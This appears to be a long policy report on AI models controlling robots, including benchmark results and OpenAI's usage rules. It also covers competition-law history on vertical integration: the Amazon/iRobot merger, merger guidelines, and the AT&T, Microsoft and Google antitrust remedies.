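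The results depend heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests that Toloka, a company that sells training data, ran on a two-armed robot. When Astra worked directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25 percent of attempts at the easier test.

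Anthropic reached a nearly opposite conclusion with models from before Astra. Those models mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves, and did better when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. Astra's greater ability probably explains part of the difference. Another reason may be that naming a gripper position is much easier than driving the joints, because other software works out the angle of each joint.

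### Where general models succeed and fail

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports the broadest test so far. The benchmarking firm gave general models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

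GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes that involved playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. On the other seven tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

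A simulator may also represent friction and soft materials poorly, so tests on real robots matter more. XDOF, a robotics company, had GPT-6.2 Astra attempt each of 16 tasks 30 times with real two-armed robots. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the model succeeded in 41.2 percent of attempts, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model was also the first to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts.

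Precise contact is much harder for these models than moving objects around. In a test that 虎嗅网 describes, GPT-6 Astra picked up and placed blocks in 19 of 20 attempts but completed a puzzle, which requires pushing pieces accurately into place, in only 2 of 20. Specialised models can do such work from images alone, even though a camera cannot show how hard a hand is pressing. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an engineer who devised a set of difficult tests for humanoids told Scientific American that the developer Physical Intelligence had robots inserting keys without force sensing, after training on hundreds of demonstrations. Practice at the specific task and quick corrections may therefore matter more than a sense of touch.

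Astra struggles with quick corrections because the version Williams describes pauses for seconds at a time to reason. It is also far too large to run inside a robot, so a robot would need a smaller local model in case the internet connection failed. Researchers disagree about whether this division of labour will last. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could well handle both reasoning and movement, while Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over everything.

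Cost is another limit. Toropov puts the price of running GPT-6 Astra at about $5 an episode. Agility rents out its humanoid Digit for about $8,500 a month, which would pay for 1,700 episodes, or about 57 a day. If each episode moved one container, that would be too few for the robot to be of much use in a warehouse.

These limits may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into one index, in which general models now rank first and second. It found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but in the next three months the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold, enough to raise a 2 percent success rate to 30 percent. Playground also projects that within a year the best system could complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, for about $12 each. This projection is quite uncertain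 because it assumes that three months of unusually fast progress will continue for another year.

### More suppliers, each a possible competitor

If general models become good enough, a robot maker will be able to choose among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and perhaps others, and no single company could easily shut it out. Switching might also be quick. In Artificial Analysis' test, a model needed only five practice episodes per task, whereas Apptronik might need months to prepare a different robot model for its customers' work. But the maker would still have to repeat its safety tests, and the replacement model would have to be nearly as good. If the gap were like the one between 61 successes and 43, the maker could lose many of its buyers.

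A supplier that charges for use of its general model loses years of income when it cuts off a customer, which weakens its incentive to do so. Suppose, using invented figures, that it makes a profit of $200 a month from each of the customer's robots for five years, or $12,000 in all, and would make $15,000 on each robot of its own. Even if the customer had no other source, cutting it off would be profitable only if more than 80 percent of the customer's buyers switched to the supplier's robot. If competition reduced the monthly profit to $20, the threshold would fall to 8 percent, but the same competition would give the customer other models to choose from, which is its main protection.

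If OpenAI sells a humanoid, it will compete with the robot makers it supplies. Musk controls both Grok's developer and Tesla, and Google has hired a senior robot engineer from Boston Dynamics. A robot maker could therefore have several possible suppliers, most of which also compete with it. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers could put a rival at a disadvantage without refusing service, by answering its requests more slowly, as in Besanson's analysis. Even small extra delays would impair a robot that already waits seconds for each command.

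OpenAI also restricts one way a robot maker could become independent of it. Williams expects developers to use Astra to create simulations and training data for robots, and a maker could use that data to train the small, fast model its robot needs on board. But OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using its models or their outputs to help train alternatives to those models. The ban covers training data, training tasks and feedback such as scores and corrections.

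It is unclear whether this rule covers a small model for a robot's arms. Such a model complements Astra if it only carries out Astra's plans, but it looks much more like a substitute if the maker later drops Astra and relies on the small model alone. OpenAI justifies the rule by saying that training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a reasonable concern for a machine that can hurt people, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competition, and the company can grant exceptions to customers it chooses.

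### OpenAI's rules for other companies' robots

A supplier of a general model can act as a checkpoint if it sets rules for its customers and enforces them. OpenAI's usage policies contain no rule written for robots or other physical machines, though several general rules could still apply to them. Its *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular products, and the May 2025 version of its services agreement with businesses don't contain one either.

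| Rule | Document | Possible meaning for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Usage policies | OpenAI could cut off the maker of an armed robot |
| No automated high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, such as "product safety components", without human review | Usage policies | The model could not be the only system that stops the robot for a person |
| OpenAI may withhold access to protect its service, its users "or anyone else" | Usage policies | It could act on behalf of an injured bystander |
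| OpenAI may suspend a customer, if necessary without notice, over a "credible risk of harm" | Services agreement | It could act before an accident |
| Users must supervise AI agents as closely as the possible consequences require | Service terms | The robot's owner would be responsible for supervision |

The rule on safety components is probably the most important for robots, but also the least certain. A system that detects people near a robot is arguably a safety component. Nobody can review its decisions in the fraction of a second before a collision, so a maker that followed the rule strictly would need a separate safety system. But OpenAI may have written the rule with other products in mind, and the rule leaves unclear whether an ordinary movement near a person counts as a high-stakes action.

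OpenAI has strong power over a careless robot maker because Astra runs on OpenAI's servers and the robot can't keep a copy. Suddenly suspending access could be dangerous if the robot were carrying something heavy or standing on two legs, so the robot would need local software to put the load down and come to rest. OpenAI evidently knows this, since its advertisement for firmware engineers asks for fault recovery and a safe state in its own robots.

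OpenAI has weaker information about how its model is used. It receives the camera images and the instructions, and its services agreement lets it use them to enforce its policies. But none of the three documents requires a customer to tell OpenAI that the model is controlling a machine. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that general AI agents may soon be able to use any internet-connected robot as a tool. An owner could then connect a robot to Astra without telling the robot's maker or OpenAI. OpenAI's policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so a robot maker that wants to test whether Astra obeys dangerous commands should probably ask OpenAI first.

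OpenAI also has limited financial reason to look for faults. Its services agreement generally caps what it owes a customer at the previous twelve months' fees, and the customer must cover third-party claims over the customer's own products. If a robot injured someone, its maker would therefore probably bear most of the cost. OpenAI would still want to protect its reputation, since an accident involving a humanoid would attract a lot of attention.

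Figure's departure removed a possible safety check, because OpenAI could no longer withhold its models from Figure on safety grounds. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever threatened to do so. OpenAI's own humanoid will also lack this check from a separate supplier. OpenAI could apply the same usage rules to its own robot, but it would lose sales by enforcing them. It has advertised for a lead safety engineer to work on the robot from the earliest stage of design, and outside evaluators already examine some of its models. If the first robots work beside OpenAI's own staff, OSHA could penalise the company as an employer, as it can with Tesla, but not as the robot's manufacturer.

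## Amazon and iRobot: a stopped merger and the reach of merger law

Figure and OpenAI could start building what they had once left to others without a competition authority's permission, but Amazon needed that permission to buy a robot maker. In August 2022, it agreed to pay $1.7 billion for iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba robot vacuum. European objections ended the deal 18 months later. In December 2025, iRobot filed for bankruptcy, and its Chinese manufacturer took it over.

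The main concern was rivals' access to buyers. Amazon ran the shop where many people bought their vacuums, including those of iRobot's competitors, and Alexa, the voice assistant that could control them. It didn't supply iRobot with chips or AI models.

### What the Commission feared

The European Commission's *Commission sends Amazon Statement of Objections over proposed acquisition of iRobot* (2023) lists four things Amazon might do to rival robot vacuums. It could remove them from its shop, show them lower in search results and advertisements, deny them labels such as "Amazon's choice", or make it more expensive for their makers to advertise and sell there. The Commission thought Amazon could hurt rivals this way because shoppers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain relied on it to discover and buy robot vacuums.

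The Commission expected Amazon to have an incentive to favor Roomba, because Amazon would gain more from extra Roomba sales than it would lose on other brands. The Commission counted data from iRobot's users among the gains. It had studied the companies' internal documents and questioned vacuum makers and other online shops, but its public summary gives no figures.

An example with invented numbers shows how the merger could create this incentive. Suppose Amazon earns €80 in commission and advertising on every robot vacuum it sells, whatever the brand. If it owned iRobot, it would earn €160 on a Roomba, because it would also get the manufacturer's profit. Suppose also that 100 shoppers would each have bought a rival's vacuum, and Amazon would have earned €8,000 from those sales.

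| What Amazon does to rivals | Buy a Roomba | Still buy a rival on Amazon | Shop elsewhere | Amazon earns without iRobot | Amazon earns with iRobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Shows them lower in the results | 40 | 45 | 15 | €6,800 | €10,000 |
| Removes them | 45 | 0 | 55 | €3,600 | €7,200 |

If Amazon owns iRobot, it gains €2,000 by hiding rivals but loses €800 by removing them. Without iRobot, it loses money either way. Hiding rivals is also harder to prove than removing them, because Amazon adjusts its search results for many legitimate reasons.

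The published objections concern prices, quality and innovation, not product safety. But a large shop like Amazon can also protect buyers from dangerous products, because it sees complaints and returns and can stop selling a vacuum whose battery catches fire. In the example, Amazon would give up €80 for each dangerous rival vacuum it declined to sell but €160 for each dangerous Roomba, so the merger would have weakened its incentive to act against iRobot in particular.

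### Why Britain allowed it

Five months before the Commission sent its objections, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared the deal after an initial investigation. The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Amazon.com, Inc of iRobot Corporation* (2023) also concludes that Amazon could harm rival vacuum makers. Nearly all robot vacuums in Britain were sold online, and the two companies' online shops handled 70 to 80 percent of those sales, almost all through Amazon.

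However, the CMA did not find that Amazon had a clear incentive to favour Roombas. Amazon's profit margins alone suggested that doing so would be profitable, but Amazon would also lose advertising revenue from iRobot's rivals, and some shoppers would go elsewhere, perhaps for the rest of their shopping too. Ecovacs and Eufy both sold more robot vacuums in Britain than iRobot, so many customers who wanted another brand might not accept a Roomba. iRobot made only $11 million of its $1.2 billion revenue in Britain.

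The CMA relied heavily on the small size of the British market. Market size matters because the gain from hiding rivals grows with the number of shoppers, while some of the costs are the same in any market. Suppose that hiding rivals earns Amazon €20 per shopper, as in the example, but costs it €1 million a year in lost goodwill and legal trouble. It would be profitable only in a country with more than 50,000 such shoppers a year. Robot vacuums sold much better in several other European countries than in Britain, so the British and European authorities could both have been right.

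The CMA also found a realistic prospect that Amazon would have launched its own robot vacuum without the merger, but thought enough competitors would remain. It also considered whether Amazon could weaken competing smart-home systems by denying them access to Roombas and their data, but those systems could work with other vacuums, many of them just as capable.

### How the deal ended

Investors didn't expect the European objections. iRobot's shares had soared on rumours that the Commission would follow the CMA, according to SCL's *Amazon/iRobot* (2023). On 18 January 2024 the Commission told Amazon it intended to block the purchase (Slaughter and May, 2024). Amazon had offered no commitments to address the objections, such as equal treatment for rival vacuums. On 29 January the companies abandoned the deal, saying there was "no path to regulatory approval in the European Union" (quoted in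 Confino, *Amazon’s failed iRobot deal is European regulators’ latest win*, 2024).

The FTC was also investigating the deal but never sued, and no court reviewed either authority's case. After the companies withdrew, the FTC said it had significant concerns about Amazon favouring its own products and about the effects on innovation, new competitors and privacy.

Evans (2024) questions whether the Commission could credibly have blocked the deal, because the EU's Digital Markets Act already prohibited much of the conduct the Commission feared. The act regulates the largest online platforms, and since March 2024 it has barred Amazon from ranking its own products more favourably than those of other sellers. The objection is serious because relying on a rule against the harmful conduct would have allowed iRobot to gain a rich owner. But the act doesn't generally require a marketplace to stock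 a rival's product or keep its fees low. An authority would also have to detect bias in a ranking system that only Amazon fully understands, whereas a blocked merger needs no further monitoring.

### Did the objections destroy iRobot?

iRobot announced on the day the deal ended that it would cut about 31 percent of its staff. Amazon paid it a $94 million termination fee, but sales kept falling, and American tariffs later raised the cost of its vacuums. By late 2025 it owed about $350 million to Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured most of them. In the bankruptcy, Picea exchanged its claims for all of iRobot's shares, and the existing shareholders received nothing.

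*Whose Failure Is the Failed Amazon/iRobot Merger?* (Radic and Pekarovic, 2024) was already part of the argument about blame long before that. Colin Angle, iRobot's co-founder and former chief executive, blamed the regulators. In his view, they stopped an American company from rescuing a competitor, and a Chinese company got it instead. The long wait did hurt iRobot. In July 2023, while the authorities were still investigating, it borrowed $200 million to keep operating. Amazon then lowered its offer to $1.4 billion, the figure reported in Silicon UK's *European Commission Cites Competition Concerns Over Amazon’s iRobot Deal*. Picea later bought the loan, which helped it take control of iRobot.

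The other reading is that iRobot was already failing. Its revenue fell by 24 percent in 2022, before the Commission opened its investigation, then by 25 percent in 2023 and 23 percent in 2024. Sales did not fall faster after the deal collapsed, as they should have if the objections had caused the decline. Chinese competitors had sold vacuums with laser navigation for years before iRobot introduced its first in 2025.

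The sales figures favour this second reading as an explanation of why iRobot needed rescuing, but they don't show that Amazon would have failed to rescue it. Amazon could have covered several years of losses and funded new products, so the objections probably deprived iRobot of its best chance of remaining a well-funded competitor.

The bankruptcy can't show whether the Commission was right about foreclosure, because Amazon never owned iRobot and so never gained the extra reason to hide iRobot's rivals. A company's later failure also doesn't prove that buying it would have been harmless. European law lets merging companies argue that the target would soon leave the market anyway, that no less harmful buyer exists and that the target's assets would disappear without the merger. iRobot would have struggled to meet these conditions, because it survived for almost two years after the merger was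 stopped and another buyer then kept the brand on sale.

The buyer, Picea, also integrated vertically, by adding a well-known brand to its factories. Picea doesn't run Europe's main online shop for vacuums, so it can't hide rival products there as Amazon could have. But its ownership raises the same worry about foreign control of home robots that led to the American restrictions of July 2026. Those restrictions probably cover new foreign-made Roombas, which weigh well over 4.4 pounds.

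### Europe's new merger guidelines

The Commission has since rewritten its guidance on mergers. It published a draft in April 2026 and adopted the final text on 7 December, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The new guidelines apply to mergers that companies notify from January 2027. They replace both the 2004 guidelines on horizontal mergers, which join competitors, and the 2008 guidelines on vertical and other mergers.

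Under the old approach, the type of merger largely determined which harms the Commission examined. The law firm Weil (2026) counts eight kinds of harm in the draft, any of which can apply to any merger. This suits mergers between companies whose relationship doesn't fit one category. Amazon sold iRobot's products, for example, but the CMA thought it might also have become a competitor.

One of the eight theories is "entrenchment", in which an already dominant company gains something that makes it harder to challenge. According to Weil, the Commission would not have to show that the company would also foreclose rivals. In 2023 the Commission investigated whether acquiring iRobot would strengthen Amazon's position as a marketplace, but the objections it announced concerned only the market for vacuums. With the entrenchment theory, it might have pursued both concerns.

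The draft also covers the longer-term effects of foreclosure. In the earlier example, Amazon lost €800 by removing rivals from its shop, but it might recover the loss several years later if those rivals became too small to develop good vacuums. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) explains that the draft is aimed at markets where companies need scale, data or a critical mass of customers to survive. The market for robot models fits that description well, though courts require stronger evidence for effects further in the future.

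Merging companies can present a "theory of benefit", an account of how the merger would cut costs or increase investment, innovation or resilience. Weil reports that the Commission would judge evidence of benefits by the same standard as evidence of harm. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the Commission has never cleared a merger on the grounds that its benefits outweighed its harm to competition.

A robot maker could now argue that buying a gearbox supplier would protect it from shortages, but under the draft, the benefits have to reach the same customers the merger would otherwise harm. If the supplier also serves two competing robot makers, a steadier supply for the buyer's customers wouldn't compensate the competitors' customers for higher prices. The resilience argument therefore works best when rivals have other suppliers, but then the merger would probably have been approved anyway.

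Cleary Gottlieb expected the draft to make the Commission neither stricter nor more lenient overall, though it might favour some mergers that increase efficiency and be tougher on dominant buyers. The draft also included an "innovation shield" to reassure companies that certain purchases of small innovative firms are unlikely to cause problems. Start-up purchases can qualify even above some market-share limits, but not if the buyer is a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, as Amazon is. EUbusiness lists the shield, the longer-term benefits and the revised guidance on foreclosure among the main elements of the final text.

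Few mergers will meet serious resistance under any version of the guidelines. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* reports that the Commission cleared over 99 percent of the mergers it ruled on in the past ten years, about 95 percent of them unconditionally. These figures understate the Commission's influence because they leave out deals, like Amazon's, that companies abandon before a decision.

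### The American guidelines

In 2021 the FTC withdrew its approval of the vertical merger guidelines it had issued a year earlier, because it considered their economic theories unsound. In 2023 it and the Department of Justice published the current guidelines, which cover all mergers and are less permissive. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman under President Trump, confirmed in 2025 that these remained in effect and praised the stability of keeping them, according to the FTC.

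The Department of Justice's *Guideline 5* covers mergers that could limit rivals' access to a product, a service or a "route to market", such as an online shop. The agencies ask whether rivals have good substitutes, how much they need what the merged firm controls, how much they matter for competition and how closely the merged firm competes with them. If the merged firm would control more than half of the supply of what rivals need, the agencies generally infer that it has or is close to having monopoly power. Amazon's share of British robot-vacuum sales would have been far above that level.

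The agencies give little weight to a promise not to harm rivals if the company would profit from breaking it. They are also sceptical of the defence that a merger removes a double markup. They check whether the merged firm would really use more of its own input, whether a contract could achieve the same result, and whether the firm would still want to cut its robot's price. It might not, because a cheaper robot could take sales from rivals that buy its AI model.

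The agencies also consider whether an industry is becoming more vertically integrated. If a robot maker buys a model developer because its competitors have already bought their own, that defensive motive can count against the merger.

American merger guidelines don't bind the courts, which have the final say if a company fights. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that the FTC now challenges mergers only in federal court, instead of starting some cases before its own administrative judge. The agencies may also start reviews with less information. Koenig (2026), in *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*, reports that a Texas judge struck down a more detailed notification form in use since 2025.

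### Deals that merger review can miss

In August 2024, seven months after giving up iRobot, Amazon hired three of the four founders of Covariant and about a quarter of its staff. Covariant, a Californian start-up, made AI models for robot arms that pick goods in warehouses. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to those models. Covariant stayed independent and could keep selling to others.

American companies generally have to report large purchases of shares or assets before completing them. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one usually doesn't, and neither does hiring staff. A whistleblower complained to American authorities that Amazon had designed the Covariant deal to avoid a merger review. Amazon could answer that it left the technology available to everyone.

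The licence leaves less competition than that answer suggests. Covariant's customers, including Otto, a German retailer that competes with Amazon, could still buy its existing model, but several of the people most able to improve it now worked for Amazon. An authority reviewing a full takeover would have asked whether those customers had another good supplier, but without a review, nobody had to answer that question before the three founders left.

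Merger law can cover such deals if an authority defines a merger broadly. In 2024 the CMA decided that it could review a deal in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and licensed its models. It then cleared the deal. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's revenue was too small for a European review. American authorities can challenge a deal that companies did not have to report, but they have to find out about it first.

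| How a company adds a layer | Example | Review beforehand | What an authority can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys another company | Amazon and iRobot | Usually, if the deal is large enough | Seldom undo it, since separating merged firms is difficult |
| Hires staff and licenses technology | Amazon and Covariant | Often none | Sometimes treat it as a merger |
| Takes a small stake and cooperates | Google and Apptronik | Only if it gains enough influence | Examine exclusive terms |
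| Builds the layer itself | Figure's actuators and AI model | None | Act only if the company abuses market power |

Merger law reasonably excludes internal growth, because a company that builds its own robot model usually adds a competitor, whereas one that buys a model developer may remove an independent supplier. But internal growth can give a company as much control as a purchase would, as with Nvidia's simulator and robot models.

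SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics division, by contrast, was easy for authorities to see. ABB, a Swiss engineering company that makes industrial robot arms, agreed in October 2025 to sell the division for about $5.4 billion. The sale needed approval in the European Union, the United States and China, and the companies expected to complete it in mid-to-late 2026. SoftBank also controls the processor designer Arm and is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so the deal puts robots and processor designs under one owner that also has a financial interest in AI models.

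The risk of foreclosure looks modest. Arm licenses its designs to chipmakers, not to ABB's competitors, so it would struggle to degrade only the chips that end up in those competitors' robots. SoftBank owns a minority of OpenAI, and the other shareholders would bear most of the cost if OpenAI refused to supply a rival robot maker. Still, the authorities could request internal documents and question competitors before the sale closed. China could also use its review to demand supply commitments, as it did when Nvidia bought Mellanox. Covariant's customers had no such protection, although they probably depended more on its model than most robot makers depend on ABB.

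## The Bell System, Microsoft and Google Search: three court remedies

If an authority cannot stop integration through merger law, it has to show that the company abused its power and persuade a court to order a remedy. American authorities have done this with AT&T in telephones, Microsoft in personal computers and Google in online search. Robot makers may repeat the claim that a product is safe only if one company controls all of it. The AT&T case includes the best historical test of that claim.

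### AT&T's ban on other companies' equipment

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, covered every layer of the telephone business. Bell Laboratories designed the equipment, Western Electric made it, local Bell companies connected about four fifths of American telephones, and another division carried long-distance calls. Customers rented their telephones and could not attach their own equipment. AT&T wrote this ban into its tariffs, the prices and conditions it filed with the FCC.

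The Hush-A-Phone was a plastic cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing. Its maker complained about the ban in 1948, and the FCC dismissed the complaint seven years later because it thought the cup made callers harder to hear. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956). Callers could get the same result by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and the court held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

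The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did no harm, but it let AT&T write the new tariff. AT&T continued to ban devices that linked its network to another communications system. The FCC accepted the tariff in 1957 and quoted the ban to people who asked about attachments, without questioning whether it was lawful.

This ban hurt Thomas Carter, a Dallas businessman. His Carterfone linked a telephone to a two-way radio, so a caller could talk to someone in a truck or on a ranch. An operator placed the handset in a cradle, and the device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the caller spoke. Carter sold 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned customers of penalties for using them.

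The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) records AT&T's defence that it needed absolute control over every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole. AT&T said that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that the makers of that equipment would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but still favoured a general ban, for fear of serious damage to the network.

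The commissioners found no evidence that this risk was substantial. They struck down the tariff because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T could still refuse harmful devices and set reasonable standards for the others. If it improved the network, it could revise the standards, and owners of outdated devices would have to modify or stop using them.

### From AT&T's protective device to a public standard

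According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T replaced the ban in January 1969 with a requirement that customers connect their own equipment only through a protective device supplied by AT&T. AT&T's own telephones did not need the device, so competitors' products cost more to use. The new tariffs also barred customers from supplying their own dial or any other unit for signalling a call's destination to the network. Critics complained to the FCC that this ban, too, applied whether or not the unit was harmful. The FCC let the tariffs take effect, though Nicholas Johnson, the commissioner who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented.

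AT&T's concern had some basis. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that uncontrolled connections could do harm. Faulty equipment could put a dangerous voltage on the line and injure a repair worker, or send a signal strong enough to disturb other people's calls. But the panel thought technical standards with certification could prevent this as well as AT&T's device could.

State regulators then looked for actual damage in AT&T data on 1,523 problems with customers' equipment. In April 1973 they concluded that such equipment had made telephone service worse. History of Computer Communications reports that five weeks later the FCC reviewed the same data and could not find "statistically meaningful differences" between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

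A count of problems cannot show that outside equipment is worse unless we also know how many devices were in use. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 of 100,000 customer-owned devices and 10,000 of a million company-owned devices failed, both groups would have a failure rate of 1 percent. NHTSA has the same problem with Tesla's crash reports, which don't include mileage.

The FCC adopted a registration programme in 1975. A manufacturer had its equipment tested against published electrical limits and sent the results to the FCC, which issued a registration number. The customer could then plug the equipment into a standard socket without AT&T's protective device. AT&T and state regulators fought the change in court, and the programme took full effect only in 1977.

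Registration took the decision away from AT&T, which competed with the applicants. It also narrowed the definition of harm to four things: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the network's equipment, faulty billing, and worse service for other people. A device that only made its owner hard to hear did not count as harmful. Under these rules, customers could connect answering machines, fax machines and modems from many manufacturers.

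### Why the 1982 settlement split AT&T

Registration opened the market for telephones but left AT&T in control of the local wires. Every long-distance call needed those wires at both ends, including calls carried by AT&T's new competitor, MCI. MCI's customers had to dial more than 20 digits per call because AT&T did not give MCI the same kind of connection it gave its own long-distance service. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974.

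Regulators capped local rates, so AT&T could not take its full monopoly profit from the local wires. That gave it a reason to keep competitors out of long-distance service and take the profit there instead. The single-profit argument does not hold for a regulated monopolist, as Riordan's railway example also suggests.

AT&T could also shift costs from long-distance to local service. Suppose a switching centre costs $10 million a year and handles equal amounts of local and long-distance traffic. If AT&T assigned $8 million of the cost to local service instead of $5 million, regulators would let it collect $3 million more from local customers. Its long-distance service would then seem $3 million cheaper to run, and AT&T could undercut an equally efficient rival.

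An authority could in theory have banned both practices, but only AT&T's engineers and accountants knew exactly how the network worked and what it cost. Former FCC officials testified that the agency had been unable to control the company. William Baxter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, therefore wanted structural separation, under which local companies would have no long-distance business and so no reason to give MCI a bad connection.

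In January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local companies, which became seven independent regional ones on 1 January 1984. It kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The regional companies had to offer every long-distance carrier an equally good connection. The settlement also kept them out of long-distance service and equipment manufacturing, so that they would not acquire AT&T's old incentives.

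That second set of rules was hard to administer. A regional company that wanted to enter a forbidden business had to ask the trial judge, Harold Greene, for a waiver, and by the early 1990s these requests took years. Congress replaced the rules in 1996.

### Prices, entry and innovation after the break-up

The clearest result was that new firms entered the market. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to just over half in 1995. Its equipment business also lost guaranteed buyers. *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (Olley and Pakes, 1996) reports that the local Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 but only 58 percent in 1986. The number of equipment makers roughly doubled between 1972 and 1987.

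Olley and Pakes also found that the industry became more productive, mostly because production moved from less efficient plants to more efficient ones. Registration and the break-up both contributed, and their effects are hard to separate.

The evidence on prices is weaker. Long-distance calls became much cheaper, but the FCC was also cutting the fees that long-distance carriers paid to local companies and moving those costs onto customers' monthly bills. Taylor and Taylor (1993), in *Postdivestiture Long-Distance Competition in the United States*, concluded that the lower fees could account for the fall in prices. Other economists credited competition more. Many households paid more for local service, so those who rarely called long-distance could easily have ended up paying more overall.

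Many people feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 percent, and that companies unconnected with the Bell System produced the increase. Patent counts are an imperfect measure because they give a minor improvement the same weight as an invention like the transistor. Still, the result counts against the view that innovation in telecommunications needed an integrated monopoly.

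In a 1956 settlement, AT&T had to license all its existing patents for free but kept its control of the telephone market. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that the free patents increased innovation in other industries but had no effect in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out anyone who used them. An order to share a robot model might fail in the same way if the model's owner also controlled the robots or access to customers.

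### How Microsoft protected Windows

Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers in the 1990s. Developers wrote programs for Windows because it had the most users, and users chose Windows because it had the most programs. A competing operating system would have needed thousands of programs before many people would buy it.

Netscape's web browser and Sun Microsystems' programming technology, Java, threatened to break this circle. Neither competed directly with Windows, but both ran on several operating systems, and developers could write programs that relied on either one instead of on Windows. If enough developers had done so, buyers could have replaced Windows with another operating system much more easily.

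Microsoft responded by restricting how Netscape could reach users. Its licences stopped computer makers from removing Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. Microsoft gave internet providers such as AOL a place on the Windows desktop in return for promoting Internet Explorer almost exclusively. It also gave Java developers tools without telling them that the resulting programs would be tied to Windows, and pressed the chipmaker Intel to stop helping Sun.

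The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. In June 2000 the trial judge ordered the company to split in two, with one company for Windows and one for everything else. A year later the appeals court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but rejected some other claims. It cancelled the break-up because the judge had held no hearing on the remedy and had not explained how a split would restore competition. It also removed him from the case for talking to reporters in secret.

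A new judge could still have ordered a break-up after a proper hearing, but the appeals court had made that difficult. The government would have needed stronger evidence that Microsoft's conduct, and not just a good product, had preserved its monopoly. Microsoft had also grown as a single company, so it had no obvious dividing line like the one between AT&T's local companies and its long-distance division. The Justice Department, by then under a new administration, stopped seeking a break-up in September 2001 and settled two months later.

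### Engineers inside Microsoft

A court approved the settlement in November 2002. It allowed computer makers to install and display competing browsers, and barred Microsoft from punishing them for it. Microsoft also had to disclose the interfaces that its own browser and similar products used to work with Windows, and to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with Microsoft's servers.

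A technical committee of three software experts monitored compliance. The government chose one member and Microsoft another, and those two chose the third. The committee could read Microsoft's source code, and Microsoft paid for the committee's office at its headquarters and the engineers the committee hired. The committee could not stop Microsoft from releasing a product, and the government could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court. It mostly worked by finding problems and getting Microsoft to fix them.

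The rules for computer makers took effect quickly because they only required Microsoft to change its contracts. Disclosure took much longer because Microsoft had never written a complete description of its protocols for outsiders, and its first attempt was so poor that in 2006 it agreed to start again. The committee's engineers tested the new documents, partly by trying to build software from them, and reported the errors to Microsoft. The settlement was due to end in 2007, but the court extended it in stages until May 2011.

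The Microsoft settlement had mixed results. No rival operating system made much progress on personal computers, and Windows still ran on about nine in ten of them in 2011. Netscape had disappeared long before. But Firefox and later Google's Chrome took many users from Internet Explorer, and Microsoft could no longer use the methods it had used against Netscape. The settlement may have helped Firefox and Chrome, though Microsoft had also neglected its own browser for years.

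### The Google Search judgment

The case against Google began in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search advertising, through contracts that made it the exclusive default on phones and browsers. He announced the main remedies in September 2025 and in December issued the final judgment, which lasts six years.

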